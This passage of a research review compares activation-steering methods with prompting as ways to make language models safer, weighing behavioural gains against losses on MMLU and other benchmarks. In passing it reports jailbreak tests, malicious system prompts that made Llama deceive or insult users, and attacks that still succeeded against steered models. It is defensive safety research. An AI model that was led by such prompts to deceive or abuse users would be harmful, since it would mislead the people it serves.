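Every steering method recovered most of the lost compassion, but StMP recovered only 38 of the 69 lost points of honesty, compared with 51 for SwFC and 53 for StTP. The researchers chose the settings that gave the highest trait scores while keeping coherence to at least 90% of its level under the good prompt. They appear to have chosen these settings on the same prompts used for the reported scores, so the scores may be slightly too high.

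With StMP, the model's MMLU score stayed within about 3 points of its unsteered score at every coefficient tested. With SwFC, the score collapsed at high coefficients. StTP lowered it by 16 points when steering towards honesty, even though the method was supposed to leave most tokens alone.

### How the StTP detector failed

The 16-point loss arose because the classifier misclassified neutral text as dishonest. It was trained only on honest and dishonest responses, so it had no neutral category and classified all other text, such as a chemistry question, as one or the other. In Llama, it classified MMLU questions as dishonest, and StTP then moved them to a target 36 standard deviations beyond the average honest response.

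StMP used the same boundary, so it made the same classification errors. It lost little because neutral text is likely to lie close to the boundary, where StMP's push is small. For a conditional method, the size of the push on text misclassified by a small margin can therefore matter as much as how often the detector is wrong.

The failure also depended on the model. In Qwen3.6-27B, StTP stayed within about 0.6 MMLU points when steering towards honesty. The researchers think this supports their view that the loss in Llama came from the position of its boundary, not from the method itself. That is reasonable, but an operator can't know in advance which kind of model they have. The paper's first version tested honesty on 40 prompts instead of 112 and reported that StTP preserved capability across its entire range, so a change in the experiment may be enough to reveal or hide the problem.

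An operator can easily check for this by running ordinary text through the unsteered model and counting how many tokens fall below the boundary. If the share is large, the detector needs examples of neutral text in its training data. FairSteer provided such examples by training on MMLU questions, but this made MMLU a poor test of the result.

### Whether the window became wider

The honesty results for Llama can't show whether StMP gives a wider window, because the methods were not compared at equal effect. No reported StMP setting reached an honesty score of 70, so an operator who needed that score could not have used any of them, however well they preserved MMLU accuracy. The highest coefficient tested was 4. A higher one might have reached 70, but the capability loss at that setting is unknown.

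Steering Qwen3.6-27B towards compassion gives a fairer comparison. StTP and StMP raised the compassion score from 20 to 77 and 78 respectively, and each lost no more than about 2.5 points on MMLU. SwFC raised the score to 71 and lost more on MMLU, so weaker steering can't explain the selective methods' smaller loss.

The revision also tests a trait that was not used to develop the methods. A system prompt told Llama to insult people, and the judge scored how free the answers were of abuse. The score was 20 without steering, 85 with SwFC, 83 with StTP and 79 with StMP. The researchers measured the effect on general answer quality with AlpacaEval, in which a judge compares the steered and unsteered models' answers to general requests. A win rate of 50% for the steered model means no loss. SwFC's win rate was 6% at the coefficient that gave the score of 85, while those of StTP and StMP stayed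 between 44% and 53% at every coefficient.

This is strong evidence that the threshold widens the range of steering strengths that improve safety before capabilities suffer, since the behavioural scores were similar and the capability losses were vastly different. However, the researchers measured abuse while steering at layer 26 and the win rate at layer 29, so SwFC's loss at layer 26 may have been smaller. The judge also found SwFC's answers coherent, but that score would not have shown a loss in general usefulness.

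The advantage persisted in longer conversations. In the first version of the study, the researchers simulated ten-turn conversations with a distressed user. By the end, SwFC's coherence had fallen from 90 to 70, and about 85% of its sentences closely repeated earlier ones, compared with about 60% for StTP, 40% for StMP and 45% for an unsteered model with the good prompt. But the compassion score of StMP, the gentlest method, also fell over the conversation, from 70 to 55.

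Steering only the model's answer is another way to intervene less, but it worked poorly here. When SwFC no longer steered the prompt, Llama's honesty fell from 75 to 38, while its coherence rose by only 2 points. Steering the prompt probably weakens the malicious instruction before the model starts to answer. The difference could be smaller for problems that don't come from the prompt.

The selective methods add almost no running time. Llama took about 61 milliseconds to generate a token with or without any of the three methods, because checking a position takes very little computation compared with a pass through 80 layers.

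### Rotating an activation without lengthening it

Adding a vector usually changes an activation's length as well as its direction. Rotation changes only the direction. It takes place in a flat plane defined by two directions of length 1 at right angles to each other, the steering direction u and a second direction w. The activation splits into a part in this plane and a remainder:

h = h_rest + p(w cos φ + u sin φ)

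Here p is the length of the part in the plane and φ is its angle, measured from w. The operator increases the angle by θ:

h ← h_rest + p(w cos(φ + θ) + u sin(φ + θ))

Suppose an activation has length 10 and points along w, and u is perpendicular to w. Adding a vector of length 10 along u turns the activation by 45 degrees but stretches it to 14.1. Rotating the activation 45 degrees towards u gives the same direction and keeps the length at 10.

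The extra length from plain addition weakens the influence of every layer after the one where it is applied. In models such as Llama, each layer rescales its input to a standard size before computing anything, so its own contribution doesn't grow to match a longer activation. A later contribution of length 2 would be 20% of the length of the rotated activation but only 14% of the stretched one. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that with a very large coefficient, the output stops depending on the prompt. Rotation leaves h_rest untouched, so some of the information about the prompt survives at any angle.

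Rotation can't move an activation by more than 2p, where p is the length of the activation's component in the plane of rotation. If an activation has length 10 but its component in the plane has length 3, the largest possible change is 6. This limits the damage a mistaken coefficient can cause, but the limit may be too low to produce the required behaviour. Rotating towards u also changes the activation's component along w, the plane's second direction, and so alters any information encoded there.

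Rotation can remove the damage caused by lengthening the activations, but it still affects inputs that don't need steering. For example, rotating a harmless request towards refusal still makes the model more likely to refuse it. An operator could use a detector to choose which inputs to rotate, but that would bring back the risk of detector errors. Angles and coefficients are also not directly comparable, so to find out whether rotation widens the window for a particular target, the operator would have to compare the capability losses at an angle and a coefficient that produce the same behavioural gain.

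### Using directions that harmless inputs leave empty

AlphaSteer, the method that Sheng and colleagues propose, replaces the fixed steering vector with one calculated from the activation itself:

h ← h + λΔh

λ is the strength and Δ is a matrix. The aim is for Δh to be close to zero for harmless requests and close to the refusal direction r for malicious ones, so that no separate detector has to make a yes-or-no decision.

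They construct the matrix in two steps. First, they record activations at the last token of many harmless prompts and look for directions along which these activations have almost no component. The set of directions with exactly none is called the null space. They make these near-null directions the columns of a matrix U and compute P = UUᵀ, which keeps the part of an activation that lies along them and removes the rest. Second, they use regression to find a matrix M that brings MPh as close as possible to r on malicious prompts. The final matrix is Δ = MP.

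In an invented example with two dimensions, harmless activations are (5, 0) and (8, 0), and a malicious one is (6, 2). The harmless activations are zero in the second dimension, so P deletes the first number and keeps the second. M then only needs to map 2 to the vector r. The malicious prompt receives r and the two harmless ones receive nothing. But a new harmless prompt at (7, 0.4) receives a fifth of r.

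The protection therefore applies to what the matrix reads from the activation, not to the vector it adds. By contrast, removing the part of a steering vector that overlaps with refusal changes the vector but still adds it to every input. As the new harmless prompt in the example shows, AlphaSteer still makes errors on harmless inputs, and these grow as an input moves further away from the ones used to build P. Some error remains even on familiar inputs, because in practice Sheng and colleagues also treat directions that those inputs use only slightly as empty.

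They tested refusal under seven kinds of jailbreak, and compared AlphaSteer with adding r to every input. All figures are percentages.

| Model and method | Attacks refused | Safe XSTest prompts answered | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, unsteered | 48.0 | 92.4 | 81 |
| Same, r on every input | 100.0 | 4.0 | 65 |
| Same, AlphaSteer | 91.9 | 91.2 | 84 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, unsteered | 20.6 | 97.2 | 96 |
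| Same, r on every input | 100.0 | 71.6 | 1 |
| Same, AlphaSteer | 97.3 | 95.6 | 95 |
| Gemma 2 9B, unsteered | 24.7 | 82.0 | 79 |
| Same, r on every input | 99.4 | 6.0 | 0 |
| Same, AlphaSteer | 98.2 | 79.2 | 79 |

Gemma refuses almost the same share of attacks under both methods, but the fixed vector leaves it unable to do mathematics, while the other method does no measurable harm. The table exaggerates the difference somewhat, because it gives only one strength for the fixed vector, and a lower strength might also have stopped 98% of attacks. Sheng and colleagues partly address this by comparing several methods over a range of strengths. As the share of refused attacks rose, AlphaSteer's scores on harmless tasks stayed nearly level, while those of the other methods fell. This comparison at equal refusal rates supports the claim that AlphaSteer widens the range of strengths that improve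 safety without harming capabilities.

The mathematics scores are all whole numbers, which suggests that each test had about 100 questions. That is enough to rule out a collapse in scores, but too few to confirm that they fell by no more than 3 points. Sheng and colleagues say they don't know how well the method works on larger models or reasoning models.

*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025), which proposes a competing method, obtained less favourable results for AlphaSteer. Its method multiplies the push at each token by a single number, so anyone can see which tokens caused the steering. The paper reimplemented AlphaSteer and plotted MMLU accuracy for both methods as the strength increased. Its own method had the better trade-off in all three models tested, and AlphaSteer lost the most accuracy in Qwen2.5 7B, where Sheng and colleagues had found almost no loss.

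Both papers compare methods over a range of strengths, so the disagreement is unlikely to come from comparing them at unequal effect. It may arise because researchers tune their own method more carefully than a rival's. It may also arise because MMLU questions differ more than GSM8K problems do from the harmless prompts used to build P, and so receive a larger share of the refusal vector. An operator can test this second explanation before steering by measuring the length of Δh on different kinds of harmless input. If one subject receives much longer vectors than the others, the operator should add prompts from that subject to the set used to build P, then check capability on different prompts from the same subject.

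## Comparing steering with prompting

Even where steering makes a model safer without harming its capabilities, a written instruction may produce the same change with less work. An instruction such as "tell the user when they are wrong" takes minutes to write and works even on models whose activations the operator can't access. Steering needs a vector, a search over layers and strengths, and software that alters activations while the model runs. That extra work is justified only if steering does less damage than an instruction with the same effect, or has an effect that no instruction achieves.

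### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison requires steering and prompting to produce the same change in behaviour, because a method that barely changes behaviour will usually look harmless. The operator sets the required gain in safety, finds the steering strength that reaches it with the least damage to capabilities, and compares the result with that of the least damaging instruction that reaches the same gain.

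In the earlier toy example, steering increased safer behaviour by 0.10α and lowered accuracy by 0.01α². A gain of 0.10 therefore lowers accuracy by 1 percentage point. If an instruction gives the same gain but loses only 0.3 points, there is no reason to use steering, even though the steering window exists. If the operator needs a gain of 0.15 and no instruction achieves more than 0.12, steering is the only option, and it lowers accuracy by 2.25 points.

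Prompting needs the same tests as steering, since an instruction to be careful can also cause over-refusal. The operator should try several prompt wordings and a full range of steering strengths, because a single clumsy instruction or badly chosen coefficient is a poor test of its method. Few studies do all of this. Raj notes that steering evaluations mostly check whether the behaviour changes, often at only a few strengths.

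### One strength against one instruction

*Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) reports the least favourable result for steering. They tested Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire that turns a short description, such as "be funny", into changes to a model's SAE features. The tool generates examples with and without the behaviour, finds features that distinguish them, and sets a value for each.

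The researchers used 14 target behaviours and 171 MMLU questions, three from each subject. They required the models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, to reason in writing before answering. In the prompting condition, the prompt included a description of the behaviour. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, scored behaviour and coherence out of 5.

| Model | Condition | Behaviour | Coherence | MMLU accuracy |
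|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | No instruction | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64.1% |
| 8B | Instruction | 2.98 | 4.62 | 66.2% |
| 8B | Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3% |
| 8B | Both | 3.86 | 2.52 | 52.9% |
| 70B | No instruction | 3.09 | 4.95 | 85.5% |
| 70B | Instruction | 3.11 | 4.95 | 86.9% |
| 70B | Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73.4% |
| 70B | Both | 3.33 | 4.41 | 79.0% |

Accuracy was 20 points lower with Auto Steer than with the instruction in the smaller model, and 13.5 points lower in the larger one. These differences are far too large to be noise. Some responses counted as wrong because the model never marked a final choice, but Sprejer and colleagues found that most of these responses were incoherent.

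However, in the 70B model, the instruction raised the behaviour score by only 0.02, while Auto Steer raised it by 0.48. The instruction may have done no damage because it barely changed the model's behaviour. The averages also include behaviours that academic questions bring out anyway. For example, both models already scored 4.9 for being professional without any instruction, so neither method could raise that score much.

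The damage was worst for behaviours that the models did not normally show. Without an instruction, the 8B model's answers scored 1.0 for humour. Auto Steer typically raised the score for a target behaviour to between 4 and 5, but when the target was humour, accuracy fell to 32% and coherence to 1.4. Accuracy was still 61% when the target was conciseness or diplomacy, which suit exam questions better.

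The tool also set the steering strength, and the researchers did not vary it. They acknowledge that a weaker setting might preserve more accuracy, and that the default strength might explain why the 8B model's performance fell more. The study therefore shows that the tool's recommended setting was a bad one for these models, but it doesn't rule out a usable strength. It also provides little evidence about safety. Sprejer and colleagues class four of the 14 behaviours as relevant to safety (persuasive, emotional, authoritative and misleading), and they steered towards all four rather than away from them.

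### Comparisons with tuned strengths

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) had already compared steering with prompting while tuning the steering strength. It tested both as ways to make Gemma 2 2B and 9B work each of 500 concepts into answers to ordinary instructions. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 2 for the concept, for relevance to the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer that gets zero on any of them gets zero overall.

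For each concept, steering was tested at 14 strengths on ten instructions. Five of the instructions were used to choose the best strength, and the other five to score it. Prompting had nothing to tune and got a single attempt, so the procedure favoured steering, if anything. Prompting still scored 0.89 on average, compared with 0.54 for the best steering method, which learns its vector by training. Steering with a plain difference of averages scored 0.24, and steering with SAE features scored 0.17.

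Prompting's score rose from about 0.7 in the 2B model to about 1.07 in the 9B model, while the best steering method did not improve. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but steering may add less in larger models if they follow instructions better.

SAE features scored low partly because of how Wu and colleagues selected them. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) found that with better selection and labelling, SAE features come close to the *AxBench* score for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute. But LoRA scored only 0.62, so SAE features would still be well below prompting even if they matched it.

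### Counting more side effects

Steering can damage more than relevance and fluency. Yang and colleagues extended the comparison with SteerScope, which uses 15 metrics to test 23 methods on the same two Gemma models. Four of the methods are baselines, two using prompting and two using fine-tuning. Eleven of the metrics measure side effects, including changes in mathematics, MMLU accuracy, social bias, truthfulness, and refusal of harmless requests. Yang and colleagues express each change as a share of the metric's full range and average all eleven, so a combined side effect of 0.10 means an average loss of 10% of the range.

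Side effects generally grew with the intended effect. In both models, no activation method at any strength tested expressed the concept more strongly than the main prompting baseline without larger combined side effects.

The best competitor was A-PSR, a method designed to imitate the effect of a prompt. It steers at every layer and learns to vary the steering strength from token to token. It beats prompting on the overall score from *AxBench*, but its combined side effects were 0.11 in the 2B model and 0.12 in the 9B.

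The table shows five methods on a subset of 50 concepts, at the strength with the best overall score. Gains in concept expression and losses in relevance are both out of 2.

| Method | 2B: gain | 2B: relevance lost | 9B: gain | 9B: relevance lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction written for each concept | 0.96 | 0.11 | 1.08 | 0.04 |
| One fixed, blunt instruction | 0.77 | 0.30 | 1.45 | 0.51 |
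| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 1.41 | 0.20 |
| Difference of averages | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| SAE feature | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

The row for the difference of averages matters most here, because CAA vectors, refusal directions and persona vectors are all computed this way. In the 9B model, this method had less than half the effect of the tailored instruction and reduced relevance about ten times as much. It did badly at ordinary strengths and would presumably do worse at the higher strength needed to match the instruction's effect.

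A-PSR looks better when the required effect is large. The blunt instruction is to bring in the concept even if the answer then makes no sense. In the 9B model, this instruction and A-PSR had nearly the same effect, but A-PSR reduced relevance less than half as much. A-PSR also reduced fluency slightly, by 0.10, while the instruction did not reduce it. Someone who needs an effect of about 1.4 might therefore reasonably choose steering, unless a better instruction could reach the same level.

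Prompting also transferred well to other languages. Yang and colleagues repeated the test in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The tailored instruction kept all of its overall gain in the 2B model and 95% in the 9B, while steering with the difference of averages kept 46% in the 2B and 88% in the 9B. Steering's effect on the concept persisted in both models, but its overall gain fell because the answers were less relevant and less fluent.

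### How far the result depends on the weights

A combined score depends on how heavily each side effect is weighted. The operator of a mathematics tutor, for example, would care more about wrong solutions than about a small change in bias scores. Yang and colleagues therefore recalculated the comparison with a million random sets of weights. In more than 99.8% of draws for each model, no other method beat the tailored instruction on both effect and side effects when every set was equally likely. The figure fell to 89% for the 2B model and 92% for the 9B when the draws favoured sets dominated by a few metrics.

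The result therefore doesn't depend on equal weighting, though an operator with one overriding concern could still find a steering method that does better on that concern. The result also doesn't show that prompting is best, because when a steering method has a stronger effect than the instruction but larger side effects, neither has beaten the other.

The targets also limit how widely the result applies. They are general concepts taken from the labels of SAE features, and the model has to mention them whether or not they fit the question. That is closer to the Eiffel Tower experiment than to steering against sycophancy. Removing flattery from an answer need not make it less relevant, as adding an unrelated concept almost inevitably does. The size of the side effects and the ranking of the methods may therefore be different for safety targets.

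The scores for concept, relevance and fluency also come from an automated judge. When Wu and colleagues checked the same kind of judge against five people, its scores correlated with theirs at 0.58, and the people's scores correlated with one another at 0.57. This level of agreement is good enough for comparing averages over hundreds of concepts, but it is weak support for small differences between methods.

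A more encouraging finding for light steering is that some weak settings improved scores unrelated to the target. When Yang and colleagues reversed the vector in the 2B model, some of the gains on MMLU vanished or turned into losses. The concept itself therefore probably overlaps with something the test measures, because a small disturbance of any kind doesn't explain these gains. In the original CAA study, too, only the safer direction of the sycophancy vector lowered the MMLU score. An operator may therefore find that the direction that makes a model safer is the one that reduces accuracy, even at low strength.

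### Precision in Claude 3 Sonnet

In 2024, Anthropic ran a small comparison of the two methods, with political opinions as the target. Durmus and colleagues wrote five prompts each on abortion and immigration, ranging from strong support to strong opposition, and measured how Claude 3 Sonnet answered questions on both subjects. These are the results for the abortion prompts.

| Position in the prompt | Anti-abortion answers | Anti-immigration answers |
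|---|---|---|
| Strongly for abortion rights | 13% | 41% |
| Generally for abortion rights | 13% | 16% |
| Mixed | 47% | 34% |
| Generally against abortion | 83% | 51% |
| Strongly against abortion | 68% | 48% |

The prompts moved anti-abortion answers over a range of 70 points, compared with 50 for the pro-life feature between steering factors of −5 and 5. The prompts also moved immigration answers by 35 points, although they did not mention immigration, and the feature moved those answers by about 22. For both methods, the off-target effect was roughly half the intended one, which fits Anthropic's description of them as comparable in sensitivity and specificity.

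The result for immigration was more one-sided. Prompts about immigration moved anti-immigration answers over a range of 51 points, while steering with the feature for immigrants taking jobs moved them over a range of only 3.9. Anthropic cautions that these experiments were limited. They also covered only the political questions, so they don't show whether the prompts reduced accuracy on MMLU.

### Where steering may still be worth its cost

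The abortion prompts also illustrate the main practical argument for steering: an operator can adjust it in small steps. Stronger wording did not reliably produce a stronger effect. The "strongly against" prompt produced fewer anti-abortion answers than the "generally against" one, and the two prompts in favour of abortion rights were equally effective. An operator who wanted a rate of 60% would have to guess at the wording of a prompt, whereas a steering coefficient can be set to any value. However, the erratic sycophancy results at large coefficients show that behaviour doesn't always change in step with the coefficient.

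Another argument for steering is that it can produce effects that prompts do not. A-PSR did so in the 2B model, but in the 9B model the blunt instruction had a slightly larger effect than A-PSR at its chosen setting. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* compared steering Llama 3.1 8B with instructing it to adopt each persona, and the results were similarly mixed. Average trait scores were close for misaligned behaviour (71 with steering and 69 with the instruction) and for personality traits (91 and 88), but steering did much worse on public figures (51 and 89).

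Hallucination was an exception, where steering scored more than 60 points higher than prompting. But the aim in this test was to increase hallucination, and a model may resist or misunderstand an instruction to make things up, so the result is weak evidence on whether steering beats an instruction to be accurate. Steered answers were also much less coherent on average, so prompting did better even on traits with similar scores when coherence is taken into account.

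I find it more persuasive that steering doesn't rely on the model obeying an instruction. A jailbreak or another instruction can override a system prompt, but a steering vector acts on the activations regardless of what is in the prompt. In the honesty experiment on Llama 3.3 70B, steering restored most of the model's honesty even with a malicious system prompt to deceive still in place. Attacks can still succeed against a steered model, as the PAIR results on Phi-3 Mini showed.

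In a related argument for their method, FairSteer, Li, Fan and colleagues (2025) describe prompts against social bias as unstable because small changes in wording alter the result. Steering can have the same weakness, as Ding and colleagues' test with new answer labels showed for Qwen2.5 7B.

Commercial experience is a weak guide so far. In *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering*, Goodfire argued that programming with a model's features can be significantly more powerful than prompting or fine-tuning alone. Goodfire was promoting its own product, and according to a February 2026 notice on the same page, it has since deprecated its SAE demo interface and API. This is not evidence that steering failed, because companies retire products for many reasons. But an operator who had built on the interface would have had to find a replacement and calibrate the steering strength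 again. Anthropic concluded in 2024 that feature-steered models would need careful evaluation before deployment.

### Steering a model that already has an instruction

An operator can also use both methods. The right baseline is then the model with its best instruction, and steering only has to supply the rest of the required gain. In the toy example, if the operator needs a gain of 0.15 and the instruction gives 0.12, steering has to add 0.03. It can do this at α = 0.3, which loses about 0.1 points, compared with 2.25 points if steering supplied the whole gain.

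The calculation assumes that the gains from prompting and steering add up, but Sprejer and colleagues got conflicting results on this from two models. In the 8B model, the instruction alone raised the behaviour score by 0.20 and Auto Steer alone raised it by 0.56, while the two together raised it by 1.08, more than the sum. Accuracy was also higher with both than with Auto Steer alone. In the 70B model, the combination raised the behaviour score by only 0.24, half as much as Auto Steer alone.

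Both results come from the tool's default strength, which was already too high for the 8B model. To test whether combining the instruction with weaker steering reduces the capability loss, an operator would keep the instruction fixed, start the sweep at much lower coefficients, and measure the extra safety gain and capability loss against the prompted model.
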